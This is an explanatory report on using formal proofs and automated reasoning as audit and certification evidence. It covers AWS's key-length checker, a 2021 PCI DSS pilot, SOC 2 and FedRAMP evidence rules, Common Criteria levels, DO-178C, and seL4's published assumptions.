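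In the new workflow, the checker runs on every code change, and a failure blocks the release. Teams don't have to prepare anything for the audit. The auditor rejects code with any warnings. Developers can suppress a false alarm, but they have to write a short explanation next to the code, and the auditor can search for the suppressions and read the explanations. AWS also runs the checker in a separate job, in case an engineering team switches off its own.

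### What AWS found

AWS began introducing the key-length checker in September 2018. Across the seven services, developers had to write only nine annotations in 107,628 lines of code. By the time Kellogg and colleagues wrote their paper, the automatic job had run 1,426 times and warned three times, and the developers quickly fixed each problem. Most developers ran the checker on their own machines first, so nobody knows how many mistakes it caught in total.

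Each team saved a modest amount of time. One developer estimated the saving at two hours every six months for this one control. In a sample of projects that used the checkers, the average full compilation time rose from 51 to 134 seconds, which the developers found acceptable.

A security team separately ran two of the checkers on a much larger body of code. One of them checks that programs use only approved encryption algorithms.

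| | Key length | Encryption algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,481,188 | 68,416,620 |
| Packages (units of code) | 254 | 37,235 |
| Passed without annotations | 215 | 37,077 |
| Passed after developers added annotations | 23 | 0 |
| Real violations | 15 | 158 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 |

AWS's compliance officers confirmed that none of the packages with violations was subject to an audit.

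The auditors accepted proofs for seven services, in which developers had annotated an amount of code equal to less than 0.2% of the 68 million lines scanned. The paper's abstract mentions the auditors' acceptance and the 68 million lines in the same sentence, so readers could easily conclude that auditors accepted proofs about all of that code. The larger scan is separate evidence that the tools can handle a lot of code with few false alarms.

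Results outside AWS were more mixed. Kellogg and colleagues ran five checkers, including these two, on 654 open-source projects and let a program infer the annotations. About a quarter of the projects passed, another quarter produced at least one false alarm, and in a further quarter the tools didn't run properly or exceeded the one-hour limit. Most of the false alarms came from the checker for passwords and keys written directly into the code. A company without AWS's engineers would probably have to do more work than writing nine annotations.

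### Why the auditors trusted the program

Companies already had many tools that search code for security bugs. Those tools usually miss some bugs because they are designed to keep false alarms low, so an auditor would still have to read the code. According to Kellogg and colleagues, auditors would rather read code than use an unsound tool, meaning one that can miss bugs, but they prefer a sound tool to both.

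They also compared their checkers with four existing tools on a public set of encryption mistakes. After they relabeled some examples to match compliance rules, their checkers found every mistake, while the best of the other tools found 88%. With the original labels, the figures were 100% and 93%. The other tool gave fewer false alarms, so a developer might reasonably choose it, but even a small share of missed violations is a problem for an auditor who wants to stop reading code.

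The auditors still had to trust the checker. Kellogg and colleagues report that auditors were willing to treat it as part of the trusted computing base, much as they treat the compiler. Auditors who read source code already rely on a compiler, which they don't normally inspect. The checker is also short, public and rarely changed, so auditors can inspect it if they want to.

I think the comparison with a compiler is fair but a little too favorable to the checker. Compilers have a huge number of users, and a compiler bug often makes a program visibly misbehave. If the checker misses a short key, nothing alerts anyone.

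On the other hand, the auditors' previous method was also hard to trust, because it relied on engineers to supply complete evidence. One auditor said the checker "eliminates a lot of the trust" they had placed in those engineers. The auditors also benefited commercially, since the checker lowered their costs and let them advertise higher assurance than their competitors.

### What the seven services don't establish

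The checkers work only on Java. They don't examine native code, which is code in other languages that a Java program can call, and a program that passes may still use libraries that nobody has checked. Under some settings, the tool also inherits known gaps in Java's type rules, so its soundness depends on conditions that an auditor should ask about.

The key-length checker recognizes four libraries that generate keys. It has no rule for keys created with any other library, so a pass does not amount to the system-wide proof that All Things Distributed described. The checker also tests only length. It accepts a 256-bit key typed into the source code, although anyone who can read the code has the key. Kellogg and colleagues built a separate checker for hard-coded keys.

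The rule was easy to formalize partly because auditors had already made it simple. Such rules usually concern a few lines of code at a time, because an outsider has to be able to check them quickly without knowing the code. Kellogg and colleagues believe tools could check any rule that auditors now check by reading source code. That seems plausible for rules like the five they implemented. Audits also cover matters the paper leaves out, such as which employees have access to data.

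All four researchers had ties to AWS. Two worked there, one was affiliated with both AWS and the University of Washington, and Kellogg did some of the work as an AWS intern. The paper doesn't name the auditors, and the researchers reporting their reactions had an interest in the tool's success, so I would discount the reported enthusiasm somewhat. That the auditors accepted the tool is more credible, because it is a factual claim they could have contradicted.

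### AWS and Coalfire go public

At least one of AWS's assessors, Coalfire, was willing to discuss formal proofs publicly. In June 2019, AWS scheduled a session at its security conference with a Coalfire representative; Chad Woolf, AWS's head of security assurance; and Byron Cook, who led its automated reasoning work. According to All Things Distributed, the session would cover how proofs create "higher-assurance models for auditors and customers". Kellogg and colleagues write that AWS and the auditors discussed how verification had improved their process, citing a recording of a 2019 talk by Woolf, Cook and Tom McAndrew.

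The blog post that announced the session discusses three kinds of property that a proof could establish:

- the code uses no weak keys
- an access policy doesn't let outsiders in, which Zelkova checks
- no network path leads from the internet to a sensitive machine, which Tiros checks

The post lists automated compliance verification among its plans for the future, although the key-length checker had been in use for nine months.

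In the same week, Cook described a more ambitious arrangement, reported in SiliconANGLE's *AWS leverages automated reasoning as its ‘secret weapon’ to enhance cloud security* (2019). An AWS control requires all stored data to be encrypted. Cook said that AWS was using program verification to show that its code meets this requirement, and that the verification tool constructs a proof that AWS can put in a file and give to an auditor, who then replays it with a simple open-source program from a third party. This would be better than the key-length arrangement in one respect, because the auditor wouldn't have to trust the tool that found the proof.

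Other sources suggest that this was not yet routine. CPS-VO's *Formal Methods at Scale*, a set of notes on a talk Cook gave that October, lists producing auditable proofs for use in audits as an open problem for some of AWS's tools. In 2020, Kellogg and colleagues described their check for encryption of stored data as a prototype. Cook may have had a different tool in mind, but the interview alone is weak evidence that auditors were accepting such files in 2019.

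According to the October notes, tracking and reporting what proofs assume about their environment is also an open problem. This may matter more to an auditor than the file format, since an auditor can easily think a valid proof shows more than it does if one of its assumptions is unreported.

Coalfire describes itself as "an advisor and/or assessor" to AWS. Companies normally pay their own assessors, but Coalfire is still not a disinterested party, so its public support for proofs counts for less than an independent regulator's acceptance would.

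### The 2021 PCI DSS audit

The next documented case went beyond source code. Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, report that AWS used solvers in its spring 2021 PCI DSS audit to check several groups of requirements:

| PCI DSS requirement | What the solvers checked |
|---|---|
| 1.3.x | Traffic into and out of the network |
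| 4.1 | Network security |
| 7.2 | Access is denied unless a rule allows it |
| 10.x | Logs contain the required information |

The solvers covered every case, whereas the earlier method relied on samples. Collecting and auditing the evidence for these controls became 10.8 times faster. Barbosa and colleagues don't give the hours behind this ratio or say whether it includes building the models, so it is hard to know how much time another company would save.

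The auditor in this case extended its evidence criteria to include output from solvers that produce auditable proofs. Barbosa and colleagues don't name the firm, but AWS's *Spring 2021 PCI DSS report now available* identifies Coalfire as the assessor.

This condition is stricter than the one for the key-length checker, where auditors accepted the tool itself. Here the solver has to produce a certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that another program can check. For the bucket policy in the earlier example, the core of a certificate could be as short as this:

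1. *p* = *c* (from the policy)
2. *p* ≠ *c* (from the definition of a forbidden request)
3. Contradiction (from 1 and 2)

The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule and that the proof uses no assumptions except those in the original question. Real certificates can be very long, but checking them is much simpler than finding them. Barbosa and colleagues say a proof checker has a few thousand lines of code, compared with a few hundred thousand for a solver.

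Solvers do make mistakes that could mislead an auditor. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example in which the solver Z3, run with a particular setting, had to find a whole number between −4 and 4 that does not give 0 when divided by 5 and then by 2, rounding down each time. Z3 reported that no solution exists, but −1 works because both divisions give −1. In a policy check, "no solution" means that no outsider can get in. A certificate lets the auditor catch such an error without understanding how the solver works.

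A certificate can't show that the solver was given the right problem. In the process that Barbosa and colleagues propose, the auditor and the company therefore first agree on a model of the system and on the controls that implement the requirement. The solver then searches for a proof, and an independent checker validates it. For example, before a solver can check the PCI DSS rule on unauthorized traffic into the buffer zone between a company's internal network and the outside world, somebody has to specify which traffic is authorized and which networks belong to the model. Auditors are used to this work, which a proof checker can't do for them.

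The 2021 case was also only a pilot on a subset of the PCI DSS requirements, according to Amrutesh and Cook's 2021 talk about the project, *How I learned to stop worrying and start applying automated reasoning*. Both speakers worked for AWS, and Barbosa and colleagues cite the talk as their source for the auditor's decision.

Two years after the pilot, one assessor had agreed to accept proofs for some controls, but the profession as a whole had not. Barbosa and colleagues still described convincing auditors to accept solver results as "a remaining challenge", and saw certificates as the way to meet it. Only one solver, cvc5, was then compatible with their process. AWS was using it to produce compliance evidence whenever possible, including for the requirements in the pilot.

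### Where the public record stops

That October 2023 article is the latest detailed public account of an auditor accepting such evidence. AWS was still using Coalfire as its PCI DSS assessor in 2026, so the practice may well have continued, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

There appears to be no comparable account for SOC 2 or FedRAMP. Kellogg and colleagues mention SOC, PCI DSS and FedRAMP as regimes with source-code rules that their method could check, but they don't specify which regime's auditors accepted the tool for the seven services. Coalfire lists FedRAMP among the programs it works on with AWS, but that doesn't show that it used proofs for FedRAMP.

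The documents that could answer the question are not public. AWS distributes its PCI DSS package through AWS Artifact, its portal for compliance documents. The package's two main parts are an attestation that AWS met the standard and a summary of who is responsible for what. Neither is a natural place for a detailed list of evidence. AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* directs customers to the same portal for the SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. A customer who has signed the non-disclosure agreement could check the SOC 2 report's list of tests to see whether Ernst & Young relied on a proof for any of AWS's controls.

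## Do SOC 2 and FedRAMP rules leave room for formal proofs?

SOC 2 and FedRAMP both permit formal proofs, but a provider gains little under either by having one. The SOC 2 rules don't mention proofs, so an auditor can accept one on the same terms as any other evidence. FedRAMP's control catalog contains two requirements for a proof, but none of FedRAMP's baselines (standard selections of controls) includes either. The newer FedRAMP 20x route encourages automated checks but doesn't distinguish a proof from an ordinary scan.

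### What counts as evidence in a SOC 2 audit

The AICPA's attestation standards are layered, as Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed Attestation Changes* (2026) explains. Section 105 applies to every engagement, the 200 series depends on the kind of service, and the 300 series adds rules for particular subjects. The 300 series has a section for SOC 1 but none for SOC 2, so the evidence rules for SOC 2 come mainly from section 205 (AT-C 205), which also applies to subjects unrelated to computing, such as sustainability reporting.

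AT-C 205 requires "sufficient appropriate evidence". Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. Collecting more weak evidence doesn't make up for its poor quality.

A proof provides a large quantity of evidence because it covers every request in the model. Its relevance depends on the specification. If the claim is that only payroll staff can read the salary files, a correct proof that the files are not public doesn't help much, since it would also hold if every employee could read them. A proof's reliability depends on the solver, the translation of the policy into a formula, and the data the client supplied.

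The client also has a lot of influence over the claim. Auditors judge a SOC 2 system against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which are broad. Criterion CC6.1, for example, calls for access controls that protect information well enough to meet the organization's objectives, and it prescribes no method. Management writes the controls, and could write either of these:

- No bucket with customer data allows access from outside the company's accounts.
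- A program checks every bucket policy daily, and an engineer fixes any violation within a day.

The solver's answer is evidence about the buckets under the first control. Under the second, the solver is part of the control itself, and the auditor tests whether the program ran and whether the engineers responded. A company can satisfy the second control in a year when several of its buckets were publicly accessible for a day.

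### Testing a solver's output

Under AT-C 205, auditors have to evaluate whether a client's information is reliable enough for their purposes. As necessary, they obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough. *What SSAE No. 18 Means for the SOC 1 Reporting World*, by the audit firm Schellman, lists this evaluation among the points that the AICPA emphasized when it last reorganized the standards. A solver's report counts as client information if the client's staff ran the solver on the client's own data.

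The auditor should first find out who chose the property being proved. If it came from AWS's built-in definition of "public", a policy that grants access to a mistyped account number can pass. That result is accurate, but it isn't precise enough for a control that requires that only staff have access. The auditor has to compare the specification with the control, which takes some knowledge of access policies but not of how solvers work.

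The auditor also needs to know whether the check included every account. If a company has 60 AWS accounts and the solver checks only 57, the report can show all passes even if the other three would fail. Deloitte's *Effective compliance and audit management using Amazon Web Services (AWS) Audit Manager* (2021) describes an AWS product that gathers pass/fail results for audits. The customer selects the accounts and can deselect services. The product uses cryptography to show that nobody has altered the collected evidence, but this doesn't show whether any accounts were left out. An auditor could compare the list of checked accounts with the company's AWS bill, although this would miss an account that an engineer opened separately and pays for with a credit card.

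The auditor's opinion in a Type 2 report covers a whole period, but a proof from December 31 covers only the policy in force that day. If a bucket was open for six hours and the check ran once a day, there is a 25% chance that a run fell within those hours. A check after every policy edit would catch the mistake if it ran every time. The auditor can test this by matching the log of policy edits against the log of solver runs. If there were 1,900 edits and 1,897 runs, the auditor would have three missing runs to investigate.

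The auditor should also look for changes to the specification. If someone loosens it in March and restores it in April, every check that year can still pass. The auditor no longer has to sample the buckets, but still has to test who can change the checker and what happens when it reports a violation. These are ordinary controls over people and software that auditors have long tested.

The best evidence would come from rerunning the check. Auditors call this reperformance, and it takes unusually little work here. An auditor who obtains the policies directly from AWS and runs a separate solver relies much less on the client.

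The AICPA also allows "direct examinations", in which the auditor measures the subject without an assertion from management. *Providing flexibility to CPAs*, from Minnesota's association of accountants (MNCPA), explains that the AICPA introduced them partly because companies can struggle to make assertions about new or complex subjects. In a direct examination, an auditor could choose a specification and run the solver independently, but the result wouldn't be a SOC 2 report.

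### Relying on a specialist

Few accountants can judge a long proof in Isabelle/HOL. AT-C 205 lets an auditor use a specialist, a person or organization with expertise in another field. The auditor must evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, agree with them on the scope of the work, and judge whether the work is adequate, including its assumptions and methods. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion.

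An audit team member who knows AWS may be enough to assess a proof about a bucket policy, but the auditor would need a specialist to judge the definitions and assumptions behind the Nitro Isolation Engine's theorems. An objective specialist could be hard to find, because much of the published work on AWS's proofs comes from people who have worked for AWS.

The rules for auditing US public companies offer a useful parallel, though they don't govern SOC 2. According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, an auditor must evaluate a specialist's significant assumptions and whether the method is appropriate, but doesn't need to redo the work. This division makes sense for proofs too, except that a computer can redo the mechanical checking so quickly that an auditor with access to the files has little reason to skip it.

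In February 2026, the AICPA proposed a revision of AT-C 205 that would define a "management's specialist", meaning an expert used by the client. The accounting firm RSM commented on the proposal in AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). Such a specialist can work inside or outside the company but can't be one of the managers responsible for the subject of the audit. An AWS engineer who proves theorems about the hypervisor might therefore qualify, but the manager responsible for its security would not.

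The draft also separates the auditor's own resources from sources of information that the auditor uses as evidence. RSM strongly agreed with this distinction. On a natural reading, a solver that the auditor runs is a resource, and the output of the client's solver is evidence that the auditor must evaluate. The revision would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, so SOC 2 auditors will work under the existing rules for some years.

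### What the reader of a SOC report would see

The table gives two invented entries for the same proof, as they might appear in a SOC 2 Type 2 report's list of tests.

| | Brief entry | Entry that would let a reader judge the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bucket policies do not allow public access. | No account outside the attached list can read a bucket that holds customer data. |
| Test | Inspected the output of the automated policy check. | Reran the check on every policy in force during the period, using a separate solver, and compared the accounts with the AWS bill. |
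| Result | No exceptions noted. | No exceptions noted. The solver returned "unknown" for two policies, which the auditor reviewed by hand. |

The rules allow the brief entry if the auditor did enough work to support it. A reader couldn't tell from the entry whether the program was a solver that covers every request or a scanner that looks for a few known mistakes. The rules also bar auditors from mentioning a specialist's work in a clean opinion, so a reader can't learn from the opinion whether anyone who understands proofs looked at the one in question.

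Some of a proof's assumptions fit naturally in a SOC 2 report, which lists the controls that the organization expects its customers and suppliers to operate. METR's report, for example, lists the controls it expects of AWS. Such a list could include the assumption that the customer removes former employees' accounts. The assumption that a compiler translates code correctly fits less well. Management can include it in the system description, but the AICPA doesn't specifically require this.

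A SOC 2 Type 1 report contains no tests of whether a check kept running, and the public SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests. A reader of either report might not learn that a proof exists.

### Examine, interview and test

For the older route, FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* cites NIST SP 800-53 together with its companion, SP 800-53A, which contains the procedures for assessing each control. They use three methods:

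- **Examine:** review or analyze documents, mechanisms or activities.
- **Interview:** question the people involved.
- **Test:** operate a mechanism under set conditions and compare what it does with what it should do.

For the access-enforcement control AC-3, an assessor might examine the bucket policy, ask an administrator about its approval, and test access by trying to open a file from an outside account. A proof belongs mostly under "examine", because the solver doesn't interact with the storage service. The assessor can still test the checker by giving it a policy known to be open and seeing whether it reports a violation. Interviews help find assumptions that nobody wrote down.

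FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for both routes. "Verification" here means confirming that the provider has implemented the measures it documented, which is unrelated to formal verification, and "validation" means confirming that those measures work. In FedRAMP's example, the provider verifies that its firewall rules are in place and then validates that the firewall is blocking traffic.

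A proof that no network path leads from the internet to a database is excellent evidence for the first step. For the second, the provider still needs evidence from the running network, such as records of blocked traffic, to support the proof's assumption that the equipment behaves as configured.

Other parts of the same rules suit proofs quite well. Assessors must review the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents or screenshots. Providers may use representative samples if they explain them, though FedRAMP notes that services with good automation often don't need sampling. Assessors should also discuss decisions with the provider's experts and do independent research to test what they hear. An assessor could therefore discuss a proof with the engineers who wrote it, but should not rely on their account alone.

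### Two requirements for proof that no baseline selects

SA-17, the SP 800-53 control on system design, requires developers to produce a design specification and a security architecture. SP 800-53 also offers "enhancements", which strengthen a control, and two of SA-17's enhancements explicitly call for proof.

SA-17(1), "formal policy model", requires the developer to express chosen parts of the security policy as a formal model, then prove that the model is consistent and sufficient to enforce them. In the bucket example, the model is the formula for which requests succeed, and the policy is that no outsider can read the files. Consistency matters because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. If a model contains both a rule that every administrator can read the drafts and a rule that nobody can, a proof assistant will accept a proof of any security property.

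The official guidance, which myctrl.tools' *SA-17(1) Formal Policy Model* reproduces, says developers can't model every component. They generally limit formal specifications to the policies of interest, such as access rules that ordinary users cannot change.

SA-17(3), "formal correspondence", connects the model to the real system. The developer has to:

1. write a formal specification of the interfaces to the security-relevant hardware, software and firmware, including their error messages and effects;
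2. prove, as far as feasible, that this specification is consistent with the policy model;
3. show by informal argument that the specification covers those interfaces completely;
4. show that it accurately describes what the developer built; and
5. describe the internal mechanisms that it leaves out.

myctrl.tools' *SA-17(3) Formal Correspondence* says the consistency in step 2 is generally impossible to prove in full, and it allows informal argument for step 4 as well. AWS's proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine goes further for the hypercalls it covers, because it connects the security properties to the source code. AWS might have more trouble with step 3. In mid-2026 the proof did not yet cover the management of PCI devices, so AWS would need at least a formal specification of that interface.

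FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition (SA)* lists all 108 controls and enhancements in the SA family and marks the certification classes that require each one. Only class D, the highest, requires SA-17, and no class requires SA-17(1) or SA-17(3). A service can therefore obtain FedRAMP's highest Rev5 certification without a formal model, whereas Common Criteria, a certification scheme for products, requires formal models at its top levels.

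A provider can still use a proof to support a control that a baseline selects. Classes C and D require SA-11(1), under which developers use static analysis tools to identify common flaws in code and document the results. The key-length checker that auditors accepted for seven AWS services would qualify. A scanner that misses one flaw in ten would also qualify, because the control does not require the tools to find every flaw.

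FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that nobody can find in writing on its website, so an assessor should not insist on a proof that no written rule requires. An agency that sponsors a Rev5 certification has more freedom. It may request additional assessment, which the provider is expected to supply. An overlay, which adapts the catalog to one kind of system, could also add the two enhancements, and an overlay exists for the security of AI weights.

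### Key security indicators in FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP opened 20x to class A applicants on August 3, 2026, and to classes B and C on August 31. Providers on this route work with key security indicators, short statements about the security they should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) listed 46 in early December, ranging from encrypting information to reviewing whether executives support the company's security goals.

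None of the indicators asks for a proof, but a solver could support several of them:

| Indicator | What a solver could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring Least Privilege | No user can reach anything outside an approved list | Whether users need everything on the list |
| Restricting Network Traffic | The configuration contains no path from the internet to a database | Whether the equipment follows the configuration |
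| Evaluating Configurations | Every bucket policy meets a specification | Whether the specification is strict enough |

Each indicator has a list of related SP 800-53 controls. In October 2026, FedRAMP added SA-17 to the list for supply chain risk, but not its two enhancements. Even a listed control has limited force, since Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Assessment* explains that assessors assess the indicator and treat the controls as context.

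The provider explains how it meets each indicator in its security decision record, which must be in both human-readable form and JSON, a structured text format for programs. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires "short and simple high-level summaries", one of which must cover whether the automation is "accurate and sufficient" to demonstrate the indicator. This requirement is probably the best opening for proofs in the 20x rules. A sound solver is strong evidence of accuracy, and whether it is sufficient depends mainly on the specification. However, a provider with an ordinary scanner can write a summary that looks much the same.

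20x also relies on repeated checks. Class C providers must check their machines and other technical resources at least every three days, and class B providers at least every seven. Suppose a bucket is open for one day, starting at a random time. A check every three days would catch it with a probability of 1/3, and a weekly check with a probability of 1/7. Using a solver doesn't change these probabilities, but running it after every edit would.

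### How a proof becomes one pass among many

In *Building machine-readable FedRAMP 20x evidence on AWS*, AWS describes a pipeline its customers can use to produce this evidence. The pipeline collects results from several services, including AWS Config, IAM Access Analyzer and Amazon Inspector. All three use Zelkova or Tiros for some of their checks, but the post doesn't mention proofs or automated reasoning. The pipeline then assigns each result to an indicator, calculates the percentage of checks that passed, and publishes the outcome in both formats.

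A percentage is a poor summary of a security proof. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if bucket *i* passes and 0 if it fails. For *n* buckets, the score is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*) / *n*

The claim that no bucket is open to outsiders is true only if every bucket passes, which corresponds to the product

*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₙ*

With 142 buckets and one failure, the score is 99.3% and the product is 0. The score would be the same if the failure were a trivial setting on an empty bucket. It also doesn't depend on whether a solver checked every possible request or a script checked a single on/off setting.

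The specification disappears as well. "Compliant" could mean that a bucket is not public by AWS's definition, or that it meets a much stricter bound that the customer wrote. The assumptions are also missing, and the cases that the solver couldn't decide may be too. AWS lists three possible statuses for a Config check (compliant, non-compliant and not applicable) but doesn't explain how an "unknown" from the solver would be reported. If the solver proves 140 of 142 policies compliant and can't decide the other two, the score is 98.6% if those two count as failures and 100% if they are excluded.

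AWS's sample report shows a related problem. It covers an indicator that requires cryptographic methods for checking that nobody has tampered with resources. The result is "compliant", with all 142 resources passing. But two of the three sources of evidence are checks for encrypted disks and for regular replacement of encryption keys. Encryption keeps data secret but doesn't by itself show that nobody has replaced a program. The sample is only an example of the format, but a real report could also combine perfect results with evidence that is only loosely connected to the indicator.

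The pipeline keeps the raw results and snapshots of each resource's configuration in tamper-resistant storage. If the snapshots include the policies, an assessor can write a specification and check the policies against it with an independent solver. That would recover most of the information the percentage leaves out, at least for access policies. An assessor can't do the same for the Nitro engine, because a customer's configuration contains nothing about the proof.

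Providers can supply more than a score. FedRAMP no longer issues templates and gives them considerable flexibility over format, so a provider could attach the specification, the assumptions and a certificate that another program can check. An assessor can't demand these items specifically without a written rule. FedRAMP could still write one for class D, where it has promised requirements well above those for the lower classes but has left the details to a pilot. The pilot is due by the end of March 2027, according to the schedule reported by FedScoop (2026).

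## What happens where certification requires formal proofs?

Where certification requires formal proofs, the outcome depends mostly on how small and stable the product is. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, requires formal models at its two highest levels. Smart card chips reach those levels fairly often, but few operating systems do. Aviation rules don't require proofs, but they let a manufacturer use a proof in place of some tests. Common Criteria and the aviation rules are both much more specific than SOC 2 or FedRAMP about what has to accompany a proof.

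### The seven levels of Common Criteria

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer states what the product is supposed to protect and supplies the evidence. An approved laboratory examines the evidence, and a government body checks the laboratory's work. The developer can take the security requirements from a protection profile, a ready-made set for one kind of product.

The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly a product is examined, not how many security features it has. The table simplifies the summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification*. "Semi-formal" means a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a standardized type of diagram.

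| Level | Model of the security policy | Specification of the interfaces | Design | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | Not required | Informal | Informal, from EAL2 | Not required |
| EAL4 | Not required | Informal | Informal | Available to the evaluator |
| EAL5 | Not required | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Available to the evaluator |
| EAL6 | Formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Complete mapping to the design |
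| EAL7 | Formal | Formal | Formal | Complete mapping to the design |

The evaluator checks that each document is as rigorous as the level demands and agrees with the next one in the chain. These documents belong to only one of six classes of evidence. Others cover testing, vulnerability assessment and how the developer maintains the product. Even a formally modeled product gets more testing at the top level. The evaluator may repeat a sample of the developer's tests at EAL6, but must repeat all of them at EAL7.

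Write B(*x*) for everything that *x* can do, and *S* for everything the security policy allows. EAL7 asks for a formal argument that

B(design) ⊆ B(specification) ⊆ *S*

If this holds, the design can't do anything that the policy forbids. (Confidentiality compares two runs, so it needs a somewhat stronger relation than this.) But customers run the code, and the claim they care about also needs

B(code) ⊆ B(design)

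For this step, EAL7 accepts an informal argument.

The history of seL4, the operating system kernel with a proof in Isabelle/HOL, indicates how much can go wrong in the code. According to Klein (2009), student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one place, the code compared a value with zero although the hardware used 255 to signal that no interrupt was active. An EAL7 laboratory would have inspected and tested the code much more systematically than the students did, so it would have found some of the 144, but probably not all of them.

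### Why the US gave up on its separation-kernel profile

In 2007 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*. AWS later built its Nitro Isolation Engine on the same separation-kernel idea.

Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B kernel earned a certificate against this profile in 2008 at EAL6+, where the plus sign means that it met some requirements beyond EAL6. Heiser writes in *Verification and seL4* (2021) that the certificate covered a relatively simple PowerPC-based computer. Klein points out that the profile concerns only keeping data separate, which is weaker than full correctness. For example, a kernel that lost every message between compartments would still keep their data separate. Heiser and Klein both worked on seL4, a rival kernel, but Klein's point about the profile is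 easy to verify.

The NSA then tried to use INTEGRITY-178B to isolate virtual machines on ordinary desktop computers, hoping to build on the existing certificate. According to Heiser, it concluded in March 2010 that validating the profile on such complex hardware was infeasible. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* lists "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms as the official reasons for ending the profile. Heiser adds that the agency stopped certifying products at EAL5 or above.

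None of these reasons is an error in a proof. The evidence covered a kernel on one simple computer. A desktop PC has far more devices and firmware, which manufacturers change often, and each change can undermine an assumption about the hardware. Cloud servers have the same problem, although AWS can limit it by designing its own Graviton processors and Nitro hardware.

The industry disagreed about what the decision meant. In 2020, Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* reported that some suppliers still used the profile as a guide, while others thought it suited only comparatively simple embedded processors. Both views are consistent with what happened at the NSA.

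Certifiers have continued to grant certificates based on formal evidence when the product is small enough. *Turnstile* (2007) reports that Rockwell Collins's AAMP7G processor, which has a separation kernel built into its microcode, won NSA certification based partly on a formal proof. ProvenCore, an operating system kernel from the French company Prove & Run, reached EAL7 in 2019.

Other vendors' products are certified at lower levels. SYSGO announced an EAL5+ certificate for PikeOS in *PikeOS achieves Common Criteria (CC) level EAL5+ Security Certification*. In April 2026, Germany's information security office (BSI) certified another separation kernel, L4Re, at EAL4+, which requires no formal model. That certificate, *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, Version CC 1.0.2* (BSI, 2026), is valid until April 2031 and covers only that version. Zorz (2026) writes in *Security certification is a snapshot,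 and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate identifies what somebody evaluated but does not establish whether the product is secure today.

### How a proof can replace tests in aviation

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation regulators accept for software on aircraft. It sorts software into levels by what a failure could cause, from Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and Level E software has to meet none. A supplement, DO-333, explains how a manufacturer can use formal analysis to meet some of the objectives that would otherwise call for reviews or tests.

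Suppose a function has to limit a rudder command *u* to between −25 and 25 degrees. A tester might try −26, −25, 0, 25 and 26. A proof could instead establish, for every *u*, that

result = min(25, max(−25, *u*))

The requirement needs to be complete. If it specified only that the result must lie between −25 and 25, a function that always returned 0 would pass. In ordinary testing, engineers measure which parts of the code their tests have run. This helps them notice gaps in the requirements and code that serves no purpose. A proof doesn't produce this measurement, so the manufacturer must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra.

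The manufacturer also has to justify three things about the proof itself:

- **The method is sound.** It must never report that a property holds when it might not.
- **Every assumption is reasonable.** The rudder proof might assume that *u* is an ordinary number. Computers also have a special value called "not a number", which a failed calculation can produce, so the manufacturer must explain why that value never reaches the function.
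- **The result applies to the program on the aircraft.** A proof about source code says nothing about a compiler's mistakes. The manufacturer can show that compilation preserves the property, analyze the machine code directly, or test it.

Some testing on the real computer is still necessary, because a proof can't establish that the software and hardware work together as expected.

Another supplement, DO-330, covers the tools and defines five qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool that writes part of the aircraft's software could insert an error, so at Level A it needs TQL-1. A proof checker can only miss an error, so at Level A it needs TQL-4 if its results are used to justify skipping other verification work, and TQL-5 if they aren't. Neither level includes objectives about the tool's own source code. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to define what the tool must do and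 show that it does it.

TQL-5 qualification is a sensible compromise between trusting a tool and inspecting all of it. The auditors who accepted AWS's key-length checker treated it much like a compiler, and there is no sign that anyone formally qualified it. A similar exercise would have taken little work for such a small program. For instance, the auditors could have planted some short keys in test code and confirmed that the checker found each one.

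### How seL4 publishes its theorems and assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* divides the results into several theorems. Functional correctness covers the C code, and binary correctness extends it to the machine code. The security theorems cover confidentiality and integrity, as AWS's do, and also availability, meaning one program can't interfere with another's access to resources. Other proofs cover the system's initial setup.

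Each theorem holds only for certain configurations, which the Foundation lists. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, for example, was finished only in August 2026, according to Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs. seL4 is still unverified when one kernel manages several processor cores or when it uses the virtualization features of Intel processors. A cloud provider that ran either configuration could truthfully say that it used "the verified kernel seL4", even though the proofs would not cover that configuration.

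The Foundation publishes the assumptions separately, in *What the Proofs Assume*, for technical readers who don't know formal verification. The table lists the main assumptions, with evidence an auditor could reasonably request for each.

| What the proofs assume | What an auditor could request |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct | Review and test records for those lines |
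| About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right state | The same, for each new release |
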